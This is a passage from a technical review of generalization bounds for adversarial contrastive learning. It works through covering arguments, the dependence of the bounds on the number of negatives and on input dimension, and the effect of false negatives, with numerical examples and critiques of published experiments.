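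### The attack inside the loss

Two encoders that give nearly the same features to every training image can share a representative when there is no attack, however much they differ elsewhere. Under attack, their features must also nearly match throughout the ε-ball around each anchor, because otherwise the attacker could find a point where one encoder fails and the other doesn't.

The worst perturbation also has no simple formula, even for a network with one hidden layer. Yin and colleagues avoided searching for it by bounding a surrogate loss that is never lower than the attacked loss and can be computed efficiently. Tu, Zhang and Tao (2018), in *Theoretical Analysis of Adversarial Learning*, treated the attack in supervised learning as a map that moves each data point to its worst position, which turns the attacked risk into an ordinary risk on a shifted distribution. The shift depends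 on the classifier, so they bounded the worst-case risk over all distributions within a fixed distance of the original.

Zou and Liu compare two encoders directly. When encoder A has a higher worst-case margin than encoder B on some tuple, the proof applies B's worst perturbation to both. B's margin is then at its minimum, while A's is at or above its own minimum, so the two margins differ there by at least as much as the two minima do. Encoders that are close at every point of the ball therefore have close worst-case margins. Encoders with similar weights meet this condition, so the proof constructs a cover of the set of weights. The resulting bound depends on the number of weights, even if many of them have no effect on the features.

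### What attacks cost in supervised learning

For linear classifiers, Yin and colleagues could measure the cost of an attack almost exactly. Let F be the classifiers w·x on images with m pixel values, where the ℓ_p norm of w is at most W, and let F̃ be the same class under an ℓ∞ attack. Then

$$\max\Big\{\mathfrak{R}_n(F),\;c\,\varepsilon W\frac{m^{1/q}}{\sqrt n}\Big\}\;\le\;\mathfrak{R}_n(\tilde F)\;\le\;\mathfrak{R}_n(F)+\varepsilon W\frac{m^{1/q}}{\sqrt n}$$

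where 1/p + 1/q = 1 and c is a constant between 0 and 1. The lower bound shows that the extra complexity is real and not an artefact of the proof. For p = 2 the attack's term grows like √m. For p = 1, which limits the sum of the absolute weights, it doesn't grow with m at all. Yin and colleagues also proved a lower bound with a factor of √m for neural networks. Awasthi, Frank and Mohri (2020), in *Adversarial Learning Guarantees for Linear Hypotheses and Neural Networks*, studied linear models and two-layer networks, and Zou and Liu cite both papers as evidence that adversarial training needs more data.

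The number of extra examples needed for robustness depends on the data. Schmidt and colleagues (2018) studied two spherical clouds of points in m dimensions, for which a fixed number of examples is enough for ordinary classification but robust classification needs a number that grows like √m. The increase may be smaller for photographs. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels in three colours, so m = 3,072 and √m is about 55. If every pixel value is 0.5, ε is 8/255 and p is 2, the clean complexity is at most 27.7 W/√n and the attack adds at most 1.74 W/√n, about 6% of the clean bound. The factor √m makes little difference here because the length of the image vector also grows like √m.

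### Linear encoders

A linear encoder multiplies the image by a matrix, f(x) = Mx. Write v for MᵀM(x⁺ − x⁻). The clean margin is x·v, and a perturbation δ changes it by δ·v. In an ℓ∞ attack, each pixel can move by ε in either direction, so the attacker moves every pixel against the sign of its entry in v:

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}(x+\delta)\cdot v\;=\;x\cdot v-\varepsilon\|v\|_1$$

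For example, if v is (0.3, −0.2, 0.1) and ε is 0.1, the best perturbation is (−0.1, 0.1, −0.1), which lowers the margin by 0.06. The ℓ1 norm appears because it is the dual of the ℓ∞ norm. An attack limited in the ℓ_r norm lowers the margin by ε‖v‖_{r*}, where 1/r + 1/r* = 1. The best ℓ∞ perturbation is the FGSM step, so a single gradient step finds the worst case for a linear encoder.

Theorem 22 of Zou and Liu bounds the complexity of these attacked margins. For p = 2, where M can stretch a vector by a factor of at most w, the bound under an ℓ∞ attack is

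$$\mathfrak{R}_n(H)\;\le\;\frac{256\,m\,w^2}{\sqrt n}\Big[a^2+\varepsilon\sqrt m\,b\Big]$$

Here a is the largest ℓ2 norm of any training image and b is the largest ℓ1 norm. The constant 256 comes from the proof, since the theorem gives only the order of magnitude. The factor m is the square root of the number of entries in MᵀM, so the bound again depends on the number of parameters. Limiting the ℓ1 norm doesn't remove this dependence here, although it did for supervised classifiers. When p = 1, the factor in front becomes m².

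In the example with every pixel at 0.5, a² is 768 and b is 1,536. An attack raises the bracket from 768 to 768 + 2,671, or about 3,440, which appears to make the bound 4.5 times as large. Since the bound shrinks like 1/√n, offsetting that increase would take about 20 times as many tuples.

However, most of the increase comes from one loose step. The proof bounds ‖v‖₁ using the ℓ1 norm of x⁺ − x⁻, which loses a factor of √m. Starting from ‖v‖₁ ≤ √m‖v‖₂ replaces b in the bracket with a, which is only 27.7. The bracket under attack is then 816, which is 6% above its clean value, the same increase as for supervised linear classifiers. About 13% more tuples would offset this increase.

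The bound is also far too large in absolute terms. If w is chosen so that clean features have length at most 1, clean margins lie between −2 and 2. Yet with 50,000 tuples and no attack, the bound on the complexity is about 3,500. A more direct calculation gives about 0.1. If the encoder outputs 128 features, the Frobenius norm of MᵀM (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) is at most √128·w². Applying the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality to the sum over tuples then bounds the clean complexity by 2√128·w²a²/√n. The 3,500 therefore reflects the covering argument and is a poor measure of how easily linear encoders memorise noise.

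### Multi-layer networks

Theorem 24 covers fully connected networks with D layers. Layer l has a weight matrix with h_l rows and h_{l−1} columns, whose Frobenius norm is at most M_l. Between layers, the network applies a function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and never increases the distance between two points. Write P = Σ h_l h_{l−1} for the number of weights. With the constant from the proof, the theorem gives

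$$\mathfrak{R}_n(H)\;\le\;64\sqrt2\;K\,\sqrt{D}\,\sqrt{\frac{P}{n}}$$

K limits the range of the attacked margins. Each layer multiplies the length of its input by at most M_l, so a clean image of length a has features of length at most a·M₁M₂⋯M_D. A margin is a product of two features, so K contains the square of M₁M₂⋯M_D. Doubling the norm limit of one layer quadruples the bound. With ten layers and a limit of 2 for each, the squared product is about a million.

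The factor √D comes from dividing the permitted error among the layers. Errors from all the layers add up, so the representatives for each layer have to be closer together in a deep network. This factor is larger than necessary because the proof replaces log(1+x) with x inside the integral. Keeping the logarithm would give growth like √(log D).

The factor √(P/n) alone makes the bound useless for practical networks. ResNet-18, a common encoder for CIFAR-10, has about 11.2 million parameters. With 50,000 tuples, one for each training image, √(P/n) is about 15. The table multiplies this by the other factors, with K set to its value for features of length at most 1. Theorem 24 doesn't strictly apply to ResNet-18, which is convolutional, so the numbers indicate only the scale.

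| Factor | Where it comes from | Value |
|---|---|---|
| √P | Covering the weights | 3,347 |
| 1/√n | Averaging over tuples | 1/224 |
| √D | Dividing the error among 18 layers | 4.2 |
| K | Range of the margins | 4 |
| 64√2 | Constants in the proof | 90.5 |
| Product | Bound on the complexity | about 23,000 |

With such features the hinge loss can't exceed 3, so a bound of 23,000 holds for every encoder, even one that has learned nothing. For the bound to fall to 0.1, n would have to be about 2.6 quadrillion. Even with the constants, the depth and K all removed, the remaining √(P/n) falls to 0.1 only at 1.1 billion tuples.

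These values of n also count independent tuples rather than images. A tuple with one negative uses three images, so 50,000 images give at most 16,666 tuples with no images in common. Training forms many more tuples by recombining the same images, but tuples that share images are not independent, so the theorem doesn't allow counting them all toward n.

Theorem 26 limits the largest sum of absolute weights in any row of a layer, instead of the layer's Frobenius norm. This doesn't help here, although a similar ℓ1 limit helped in supervised learning. The proof uses the ℓ1 norm of one of the two features, which introduces the width of every layer as a factor. Theorem 26 also follows from Theorem 24. If no row sum in a layer exceeds M_l, the layer's Frobenius norm is at most √h_l·M_l, and substituting this into Theorem 24 gives a bound at least as good as Theorem 26's.

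### What a vacuous bound can still teach

A vacuous bound gives no information about the size of the generalization gap, but its form suggests what might affect the gap. Some features of the formula, however, come from the method of proof and may not reflect the gap itself. The direct calculation for linear encoders shows that the parameter count is one such feature.

The formula also does little to explain why robust training generalises worse. Theorem 24 contains ε only once, added to the largest pixel value. With a brightest pixel of 1 and ε = 8/255, the attack makes the bound only 3% larger. Yet in the supervised example of Yin and colleagues, accuracy under attack was 49 points lower on test images than on training images, a gap they describe as much larger than in training without attacks.

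The role of the norms is better supported. Zou and Liu point out that without limits on the weights no finite cover exists, and a large enough network can then fit any pattern of random signs. Based on the bound, they recommend keeping pixel values small, for example by scaling them to lie between 0 and 1, and penalising the norms of the layers during training. They tested the norm penalty. Scaling the pixels alone achieves nothing, because halving every pixel value and ε while doubling the weights of the first layer leaves both the features and the bound unchanged.

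### Testing the norm penalty

They added λ times the sum of the layers' Frobenius norms to the contrastive loss under attack. They used the same small network as in their block experiment and again attacked the mean classifier. The table gives the classifier's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, in per cent.

| Attack | λ = 0 | λ = 0.002 | λ = 0.05 | λ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, ε = 0.01 | 67.67 | 69.25 | 68.59 | 67.65 |
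| PGD, ε = 0.02 | 46.71 | 48.17 | 48.17 | 48.16 |
| FGSM, ε = 0.01 | 67.28 | 68.79 | 68.80 | 68.80 |
| FGSM, ε = 0.02 | 45.93 | 45.94 | 45.92 | 55.64 |

In every row, at least one penalty does better than none, and Zou and Liu conclude that the results agree with Theorem 24. But the pattern doesn't fit a penalty that gradually reduces the gap. In the second row, the smallest penalty raises accuracy by 1.5 points, and a penalty a hundred times as large gives the same result to within 0.01. In the last row, the penalty has no effect up to λ = 0.05, and then accuracy under attack jumps by almost ten points. Clean accuracy also jumps, from 54.28% to 66.68%, so the classifier improved in general, and the drop caused by the attack grew from 8.4 to 11.0 points.

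Jumps like these could come from chance differences between training runs, but Zou and Liu report no repeated runs or error bars that would show whether they do. With 10,000 test images, the sampling error of each accuracy is about half a point, but that excludes variation from random starting weights and batch order.

The CIFAR-100 results are weaker. Zou and Liu tried four penalties between 0.002 and 0.02 under each of the same four attacks. Ten of the 16 robust accuracies are within 0.15 points of the result without a penalty. Four of the other six are for PGD at ε = 0.01, where every penalty adds about one point, raising accuracy from 78.49% to between 79.39% and 79.55%. The largest gain is 1.4 points, for FGSM at ε = 0.02 with the strongest penalty. One clean accuracy, 58.53%, is probably a misprint, because it is lower than the corresponding accuracy under attack, 79.44%. The other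 clean accuracies are between 80% and 86%, which is implausibly high for such a small network on the full hundred-class task and suggests that the tests used tasks with fewer classes.

Even the runs with λ = 0 penalised large weights, because every run used weight decay of 0.0005, a standard setting that shrinks all the weights a little at each step. For any layer with a Frobenius norm above 4, weight decay shrinks the weights more than a penalty of λ = 0.002 does. The experiment therefore tests whether adding a second norm penalty to weight decay helps.

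More importantly, Theorem 24 is about the difference between training loss and population loss, but the experiment reports only test accuracy. A penalty could raise test accuracy by making optimisation easier, without changing that difference. The results are compatible with the theorem, but nearly as compatible with the theorem being irrelevant to these networks.

Yin and colleagues tested their supervised theory more directly. They trained linear classifiers on only 1,000 images of handwritten digits, so that the gap would be large enough to see. A penalty on the ℓ1 norm of the weights reduced the gap under attack, and the gap grew with the number of input dimensions, as their theorem predicts. The same experiment on adversarial contrastive learning could measure the contrastive loss under attack on training tuples and on new ones, for several values of n and λ, with each run repeated using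 different random seeds.

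## Do more negatives weaken the guarantee?

The number of negatives, k, affects the guarantee in two places. The first is the estimation term, which grew in proportion to k in early analyses. Two papers from 2024 reduced this growth to log k for adversarial training. The second is the step from contrastive loss to classification, where the guarantee still weakens very quickly as k increases.

People tend to want many negatives. Li, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Consistency and Generalization of Contrastive Representation Learning*, cite up to 8,192 for SimCLR and 32,768 for CLIP, a model that learns from images and their captions. These figures come from training without attacks. Arora and colleagues' bound on the generalization gap, also for clean training, has order k√(d/n), where k is the number of negatives, d the number of features and n the number of training tuples. Lei,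 Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization Analysis for Contrastive Representation Learning*, apply this bound to an image method that used 65,536 negatives and find that it requires at least 65,536²·d tuples to guarantee anything, or about 550 billion with 128 features.

An upper bound can grow with k even if the gap doesn't, so theory and practice don't strictly contradict each other. But a bound like this can't explain why many negatives work well.

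### Where the factor k came from

The factor k is the product of two √k terms. The first arises because the anchor's features enter all k margins. If a change in the encoder shifts every margin by 0.1, the vector of margins moves a distance of 0.1√k, or 25.6 for 65,536 negatives. The older proof lets the loss change in proportion to that distance. The second √k arises because the proof matches random signs against the features of all k+2 images in a tuple, and a sum of that many random terms grows like √k.

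Lei and colleagues removed both factors, up to logarithms, by measuring changes in the margins with the maximum norm, which is the largest change in any single margin. The hinge loss with several negatives depends only on the smallest margin, so if no margin changes by more than 0.1, neither does the loss, however many negatives there are. The same bound holds for the logistic loss with natural logarithms.

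Their proof splits each tuple into k triples, each with the anchor, the positive and one negative, which gives nk triples in all. Two encoders whose margins differ by at most u on every triple have losses that differ by at most u on every tuple. It is then enough to count the representatives needed to cover the margins on the triples. If N_u is that number and 𝕽_nk is the Rademacher complexity of the margins on nk triples, then, leaving out constants,

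$$\log N_u\;\lesssim\;1+\frac{nk\,\mathfrak{R}_{nk}^2}{u^2}\,\log^2\!\Big(\frac{nk}{u^2}\Big)$$

The complexity 𝕽_nk typically has order √(d/(nk)), so nk·𝕽²_nk is about d. The number of negatives, k, cancels in this product and remains only inside the logarithm. The resulting bound on the gap has order √(d/n), up to logarithmic factors.

A numerical example shows the improvement, although the bound remains vacuous. With 50,000 tuples, features of length 1, and the complexity term at its smallest possible value, the bound is about 160 for one negative and about 260 for 65,536 negatives. Both values are well above 3, the largest hinge loss possible with such features, but the bound grows by a factor of only 1.6 when the number of negatives grows by a factor of 65,536.

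For deep networks, the bound also contains the product of the layers' Frobenius norms. *Generalization Analysis for Deep Contrastive Representation Learning* (2024) replaces this product with a term based on spectral norms, which measure the most a layer can stretch a vector. A spectral norm can be much smaller than a Frobenius norm. For example, a layer that passes 128 features through unchanged has a spectral norm of 1 and a Frobenius norm of √128, or about 11.3. The dependence on k is still at most logarithmic, and a second bound in the paper depends on the number of parameters but not on k.

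### Adding the attacker

Attacks complicate the argument because each tuple has infinitely many versions, one for each allowed perturbation of the anchor. Wen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Sharper Generalization Bounds for Adversarial Contrastive Learning*, reduce these versions to a finite number. Like Zou and Liu, they let the attacker change only the anchor. They assume that the loss changes by at most η times the largest change in any margin, and that each margin changes by at most Λ times the size of the change in the perturbation.

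1. **Cover the ball.** Choose Q perturbations such that every allowed perturbation lies within a distance of u/(2ηΛ) of one of them.
2. **Enlarge the sample.** Combine each anchor and its positive with each of its k negatives and each of the Q perturbations. This gives nkQ triples.
3. **Compare the losses.** Suppose that an encoder's margins match those of a representative to within u/(2η) on every triple. Letting the attacker choose only from the Q perturbations lowers the worst-case loss by at most u/2, and replacing the encoder with its representative changes it by at most another u/2. The total error is at most u.
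4. **Count the representatives.** The formula of Lei and colleagues applies with nkQ triples instead of nk. The factor nkQ cancels as before and remains only in the logarithm.

As a small example of step 1, take an image with two pixels, an ℓ∞ ball with ε = 0.2, and a required distance of 0.1. The four perturbations (±0.1, ±0.1) are enough, because they split each pixel's range in half. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so the same spacing takes 2^3072 perturbations, a number with 925 digits. The proof doesn't require listing them, since it uses only the logarithm of Q.

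Theorem 2 of Wen and colleagues then gives, with high probability and for every encoder in the class,

$$R_{\text{con}}(f)-\hat R_{\text{con}}(f)\;=\;O\!\left(\frac{\log(nkQ)}{\sqrt n}\right)$$

for a typical class of encoders. The printed theorem has a term that grows like √n, which would make the guarantee worse with more data. The corresponding term in Lei and colleagues shrinks like 1/√n, so this is probably a misprint.

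Wen and colleagues put Zou and Liu's earlier bound at order k/√n. They also adapted their covering step from supervised learning, where Mustafa, Lei and Kloft (2022) had used it to get a bound that grows with the logarithm of the number of classes. Ghanooni and colleagues, including Mustafa, Lei and Kloft, proved further bounds in *Generalization Bounds with Logarithmic Negative-Sample Dependence for Adversarial Contrastive Learning* (2024). They again use the Lipschitz continuity of the loss, meaning a limit on how fast it can change. Their bounds also grow like log k and apply to linear encoders and deep networks. They report that experiments on real-world datasets support the theory.

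### What the logarithm hides

A cover of a ball in m dimensions needs a number of points that grows exponentially with m, so log Q grows in proportion to m. The order log(k)/√n that Wen and colleagues advertise leaves this out. For linear encoders, their Theorem 5 uses

$$Q=(12\,n\,\eta\,W^2B_xB_\varepsilon)^m$$

where W limits the norm of the weight matrix, B_x is the largest length of an image and B_ε measures the size of the attack. For CIFAR-10, m/√n is 3,072/√50,000, or about 14, before any constants.

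The number in brackets raises this further. With every pixel at 0.5, ε = 8/255, and W set so that clean features have length at most 1, the logarithm of that number is about 10.5. This gives log Q ≈ 32,000, while log k is 2.3 for ten negatives and 11.1 for 65,536. Going from ten negatives to 65,536 changes log(nkQ) by less than 0.03%. The number of negatives hardly affects this bound, partly because the number of pixels dominates it.

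This approach replaces the dependence on P, the number of weights, with a dependence on m. For ResNet-18, the factor √(P/n) in Zou and Liu's approach is about 15, almost the same as m/√n here. Neither approach gives a useful guarantee at this sample size.

Wen and colleagues suggest two ways to reduce the effect of dimension. A suitable norm penalty on the first layer's weights removes a power of m from B_ε, but the exponent m in Q remains. Projecting the inputs to fewer dimensions reduces that exponent. With 128 dimensions, m/√n falls to 0.57. But the projection has to keep the information the encoder needs, and the bound doesn't measure how much the projection loses.

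The factor m is probably an artefact of the covering step. In the supervised linear case that Yin and colleagues solved almost exactly, the cost of an attack grows at most like √m when the ℓ2 norm of the weights is limited. For the hinge loss, it is also possible to avoid the cover. That loss depends only on the smallest margin, so the attacker achieves the worst loss by attacking each of the k margins separately and keeping the attack that does the most damage:

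$$\max_{\delta}\;\max\Big\{0,\;1-\min_i v_i(\delta)\Big\}\;=\;\max\Big\{0,\;1-\min_i\,\min_{\delta}v_i(\delta)\Big\}$$

Here v_i(δ) is the margin against negative i under perturbation δ. The right-hand side is an ordinary hinge loss whose inputs are attacked margins. The argument of Lei and colleagues applies to it directly, and Zou and Liu had already bounded the complexity of attacked margins with one negative. Combining the two results gives a bound of order √(P/n) times logarithms, with k only inside the logarithms, and the proof needs no cover of the ball. This bound is no smaller for ResNet-18, but it shows that a bound can depend on k through log k without also having a factor of m. The logistic loss can't be written in terms of separately attacked margins in this way, because it sums contributions from all the negatives under the same perturbation.

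### Experiments that leave k alone

Wen and colleagues ran experiments on six datasets. Four are tabular, ranging from Wine (178 examples with 13 features) to A9a (48,842 examples with 123 features). They trained linear encoders on these four and five-layer networks on the other two, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10. They used the SimCLR loss with a PGD attack on the anchor, and varied ε from 0 to 0.4.

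They measured the difference between training and test AUC under attack on the later classification task. AUC is the probability that a classifier scores a random member of a class above a random non-member. This measure fits the theory better than Zou and Liu's test accuracies do, because it is a gap. Each result is an average over ten runs.

In one experiment, Wen and colleagues varied the input dimension. On Wine, for example, they compared 13, 7 and 3 dimensions, and on the image datasets they compared the original size with half and double the width and height. The gap shrank as the dimension fell, which they take as support for their theorem. But fewer pixels also mean fewer weights in the first layer and fewer places for the attacker to make changes, so Zou and Liu's bound, which counts weights, leads to the same prediction.

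The other experiment added a penalty on the absolute values of the first layer's weights, with strengths of 0, 0.05 and 0.15. The gap was largest without the penalty. A smaller gap doesn't by itself show that the penalty helped, because an encoder that maps every input to zero has no gap.

Neither experiment varied the number of negatives, so the main theoretical improvement, from k to log k, is untested in this paper. Readers can't compare exact values because the results appear only as plots.

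### A rate of 1/n

Wen and colleagues also have a bound that can shrink like 1/n, which they describe as the first fast rate for adversarial contrastive learning. With 50,000 tuples, 1/√n is about 0.0045, while 1/n is 0.00002. Their Theorem 4 needs a loss that becomes flat as it approaches zero. More precisely, there has to be a constant c such that, for any two lists of margins a and b,

$$|\ell(a)-\ell(b)|\;\le\;c\,\sqrt{\max\{\ell(a),\ell(b)\}}\;\max_i|a_i-b_i|$$

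and a similar inequality has to hold under attack. Without attacks, the logistic loss meets this condition with c = 2. The hinge loss doesn't meet it for any c. When the margin falls from 1 to 0.99, the hinge loss rises from 0 to 0.01, but the condition allows a rise of only 0.001c, so c would have to be at least 10. If the margin falls only to 0.9999, c would have to be at least 100.

Leaving out constants and logarithms, the theorem gives

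$$R_{\text{con}}(f)-\hat R_{\text{con}}(f)\;\lesssim\;\frac1n+\sqrt{\frac{\hat R_{\text{con}}(f)}{n}}$$

The gap shrinks like 1/n only if the training loss under attack is about 1/n or less. Otherwise the second term is larger, and the rate is the usual 1/√n. The faster rate is possible because losses near zero vary little, so the training average is a more precise estimate. Lei and colleagues have the same kind of result for clean training.

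Training losses this low are hard to reach because of false negatives. With ten equally common classes and k = 10, about 65% of tuples (1 − 0.9¹⁰) have at least one false negative. In the latent-class model, as with a single negative, each of these tuples has an expected hinge loss of at least 1 whatever the encoder, so the hinge risk is at least 0.65 even without an attack. For the logistic loss, which meets the theorem's condition, the corresponding minimum is about 0.58 with natural logarithms.

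These limits apply to the population loss, so an encoder could in principle still memorise its training tuples and get a training loss near zero. The theorem would then bound the gap between the two losses by roughly 1/n times constants and logarithms. But the gap would be at least 0.58, so the bound would have to be at least 0.58 too. Therefore, once n is large enough for the fast rate to guarantee a small gap, no encoder in the class can have the low training loss that the rate requires.

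Using two views of one photograph as the positive pair doesn't solve the problem. Suppose that features have length 1 and that every positive matches its anchor perfectly. An anchor and an independently drawn negative have an average similarity of at least zero, because that average equals the squared length of the mean feature. Since the logistic loss is convex, the population loss is at least

$$\log\big(1+k\,e^{-1/t}\big)$$

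For k = 10 and t = 0.5, the minimum is 0.86. A batch of 512 images with two views each gives 1,022 negatives per anchor, which raises the minimum to 4.9. Reducing t to 0.1 for the same batch lowers it to 0.045, still more than 2,000 times as large as 1/n for 50,000 tuples.

Dimension is also a bigger problem for the fast rate than for the slower one. The 1/n term comes from squaring a 1/√n term, which also squares log Q. For CIFAR-10, the factor m/√n ≈ 14 becomes m²/n ≈ 189. Ignoring the remaining constants, the fast rate gives a smaller bound than the slower one only with more than m² tuples, or about 9.4 million.

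### Tuples that share images

In the bounds above, as in Zou and Liu's, n counts only independent tuples, which can't share images. A tuple with k negatives contains k+2 images, so 50,000 images allow 16,666 tuples with one negative each, but only 4,166 with ten and 48 with 1,022. With a fixed number of images, 1/√n grows like √k, much faster than log k. Adding negatives therefore barely weakens the guarantee only if enough new images are added to keep n the same, whereas actual training reuses images.

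In 2026, *A Refined Generalization Analysis for Extreme Multi-class Supervised Contrastive Representation Learning* studied tuples built from labelled data. Under mild assumptions on the class distributions, its sample complexity grows in proportion to k. This rate is not directly comparable with log k if one counts samples and the other counts independent tuples, because a fixed number of independent tuples also uses a number of images proportional to k+2. Labels also make the problem easier, because the learner can avoid false negatives by choosing negatives from other classes.

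Li and colleagues analyse one way of sharing images between tuples, a self-supervised setting in which every anchor uses the same k negatives. The learner then needs n positive pairs and k negatives in total, instead of k new negatives for each pair. They still assume in the proof that the shared negatives are independent of the positive pairs, but acknowledge that in practice a negative for one anchor may be the positive for another.

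### The factor that the logarithm doesn't reduce

Theorem 2 of Wen and colleagues bounds only the adversarial contrastive risk. Extending the bound to a downstream classifier requires a transfer step such as Zou and Liu's Theorem 16, which multiplies the contrastive risk and its estimation term by a factor α. With C equally common classes, α is 1/(1−1/C)^k, so it grows exponentially with the number of negatives, k.

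| Negatives per anchor | α for 10 classes | α for 1,000 classes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.11 | 1.001 |
| 10 | 2.87 | 1.01 |
| 100 | 37,600 | 1.11 |
| 1,000 | about 6 × 10⁴⁵ | 2.72 |
| 8,192 | over 10³⁷⁰ | 3,630 |

The theorem also subtracts β, so a perfect encoder can still have a bound of zero. But α multiplies every departure from perfection, including the estimation term. With ten classes and 100 negatives, an excess contrastive risk of 0.001 adds about 38 to the bound on the downstream robust risk. When α is this large, reducing the estimation term from k to log k makes little difference.

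The factor becomes so large because the proof's information about the classifier comes only from tuples without false negatives. With ten classes and 100 negatives, one tuple in 37,600 qualifies. Most negatives in the other tuples are genuine and contain information about how well the encoder separates the classes, but the proof discards them. An exponential α is therefore a weakness of the proof and doesn't show that robustness falls exponentially. Li and colleagues cite several papers that refine the transfer step for clean training.

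Recent analyses of clean training also have to account for the number of negatives. *An Augmentation-Aware Theory for Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning* splits the contrastive risk according to how many negatives share the anchor's label. *Revisiting Theory of Contrastive Learning for Domain Generalization* (2025) studies downstream data that differ from the training data, and one coefficient in its guarantee for k negatives increases with k.

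### Bounds from 2025 and 2026

Li and colleagues have a bound that gets smaller as k grows. Their loss, written with the temperature t and the similarity s, is

$$t\,\log\Big(\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}e^{(s(x,x_i^-)-s(x,x^+))/t}\Big)$$

Unlike InfoNCE, this loss averages over the negatives and leaves the positive out of the sum. This analysis compares the training loss with the risk the encoder would have if every anchor faced all possible negatives. Earlier papers compare the training loss with the expected loss for the same finite number of negatives, k.

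The gap then has two sources. Sampling only n anchors causes an error of order 1/√n, as before. Using k negatives instead of all of them causes another error, because the logarithm of a sample average is, on average, lower than the logarithm of the true mean. For example, suppose t is 1 and the exponential for a random negative is 1 or 3 with equal probability. With all negatives, the loss is log 2, or 0.693. With one negative, the expected loss is 0.549, which is 0.144 too low. The error is 0.072 with two negatives and 0.034 with four, so it roughly halves each time the number of negatives doubles.

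When each anchor has its own negatives, drawn using labels, the total bound has order 1/k + 1/√n. With shared negatives and no labels, it has order 1/√k + 1/√n. In the labelled case, adding negatives helps little once k is well above √n, which is about 224 for 50,000 anchors. These results are consistent with the bounds that grow like log k, because the two kinds of bound relate the training loss to different risks. Li and colleagues trained CLIP models with different numbers of negatives, tested them on classification and retrieval, and report that the results agree with their theory.

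The constants are again very large. If similarities lie between −1 and 1, the 1/k term in the labelled case is 2t·e^(8/t)/k. For t = 0.5 this is about 8.9 million divided by k, so it takes 89 million negatives to reduce the term to 0.1. The bound correctly predicts whether the error rises or falls, but greatly overestimates the size in simple cases like the example above.

Their transfer step has no factor like α. It bounds retrieval quality, the probability that a random positive ranks above a random negative for a given anchor. If the contrastive risk exceeds its lowest possible value by r, retrieval quality is at most √(2r/t) below its best possible value. However, in self-supervised training on photographs, the positive is another view of the same photograph, so the guarantee is about finding that view, which is easier than recognising the class.

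Their theorems don't include an attacker, and adding one would change the analysis. With few negatives, an attacker can fit the perturbation to the particular ones drawn, which raises the training loss, while the curvature of the logarithm lowers it. Both effects should shrink as the number of negatives k grows, because a larger sample better approximates the whole distribution, but a proof is still needed to show how quickly they shrink.

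Other recent work studies adversaries but not whether more negatives weaken the guarantee. *Contrastive Learning with Nasty Noise* (Zhao, 2025) derives upper and lower bounds on the number of samples needed when an adversary modifies or replaces training examples. This adversary corrupts the data before training, whereas the attacks in adversarial contrastive learning perturb inputs to a trained network. *Generalization Bounds for Robust Contrastive Learning* (Tran, Tran and colleagues, 2023, revised 2025) analyses encoders trained to resist such perturbations.

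## What do false negatives do to robust features?

False negatives, which are negatives from the anchor's own class, could loosen the theoretical guarantee, push images of the same class apart, or steer the training attack in a harmless direction. Under the latent-class model, a better proof largely removes the first problem, and the other two hardly arise. Those two do occur in practice because the positive is another view of the same photograph. Removing suspected false negatives makes ordinary contrastive encoders less fragile, but the gains under adversarial training have so far been small.

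### How common they are

With ten equally common classes, an anchor with 1,000 negatives has about 100 false negatives on average, and the number falls between 80 and 120 about 97% of the time. With 1,000 equally common classes, the average is one, and 37% of anchors have none. Unequal class sizes raise the collision probability τ. If one of ten classes makes up half the data and the others share the rest equally, τ is 0.28 instead of 0.1.

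Zhang and colleagues call the usual treatment of negatives practical because more classes seem to solve the problem. But *Discovering Global False Negatives On the Fly for Self-supervised Contrastive Learning* (2025) describes the harm as greater in large datasets with many concepts. This may be because training on such datasets often uses more negatives. With 1,000 equally sized classes and 65,536 negatives, each anchor still has about 66 false negatives. Labels can also hide similarity, since photographs of two dog breeds may be labelled as different classes.

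False negatives have a disproportionate influence because InfoNCE gives more weight to negatives that resemble the anchor. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 negatives are false, meaning they are images of the anchor's class, and have similarity 0.5 to the anchor, while the other 900 have similarity 0. The false negatives then have 23% of the total weight of the negatives at a temperature of 0.5 and 94% at a temperature of 0.1.

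Kalantidis, Sariyildiz and colleagues (2020), in *Hard Negative Mixing for Contrastive Learning*, studied false negatives in ordinary training on ImageNet-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes. They used MoCo-v2, a contrastive method that keeps a queue of negatives from earlier batches, with about 16,000 in the queue. Using the labels, they counted the false negatives, those from the anchor's own class, among the 1,024 negatives most similar to each anchor. The share of false negatives rose as the encoder improved. They then trained again with all false negatives removed and nothing else changed. Clean accuracy rose from 78.0% to 81.8%, which closed nearly half of the gap to supervised training, at 86.2%.

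### The price in the guarantee

The adversarial contrastive risk for one negative splits into a part for same-class draws and a part for different-class draws:

$$R_{\text{con}}=\tau R_{\text{same}}+(1-\tau)R_{\text{diff}}$$

Substituting this into Theorem 8 of Zou and Liu, and ignoring the estimation term, turns the bound on the downstream robust risk into

$$R_{\text{diff}}+\frac{\tau}{1-\tau}\big(R_{\text{same}}-\ell(0)\big)$$

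So the harm from false negatives is only the amount by which R_same exceeds ℓ(0). For the setting without attacks, Arora and colleagues bounded this excess by a constant times the within-class deviation, which combines the length of the features with their spread in the direction where they vary most. For k negatives and many equally common classes, their bound multiplies the deviation by about k/C, where C is the number of classes.

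Under attack, a linear encoder f(x) = Mx makes the excess easy to calculate. With v = MᵀM(x⁺ − x⁻) as before, the strongest perturbation lowers the margin x·v by ε‖v‖_*, where the star marks the dual norm. As long as the attacked margin is at most 1, the hinge loss is in its linear region and equals

$$1-x\cdot v+\varepsilon\|v\|_*$$

In a same-class draw, x⁺ and x⁻ come independently from one class, so v averages to zero whatever the anchor is. The middle term disappears, leaving

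$$R_{\text{same}}=1+\varepsilon\,\mathbb{E}\big\|M^{\top}M(x^+-x^-)\big\|_*$$

If some margins exceed 1, R_same is at least this large. The formula explains why the same-class loss exceeded 1 by 0.04 in the earlier worked example. The excess is zero when ε = 0, so in the linear region false negatives loosen the bound only under attack.

Training can reduce the extra term by shrinking M along the directions in which images of the same class differ. For example, suppose each image has two pixels, where the first shows the class and the second is +1 or −1 at random. If the encoder multiplies them by a and b, the second pixel adds εb² to the same-class loss on average. Setting b to zero removes this addition without losing anything the classifier needs. In the latent-class model, false negatives therefore penalise spread within a class and do not push its images apart. The positive and the false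 negative are interchangeable draws, so on average neither attracts the anchor more than the other.

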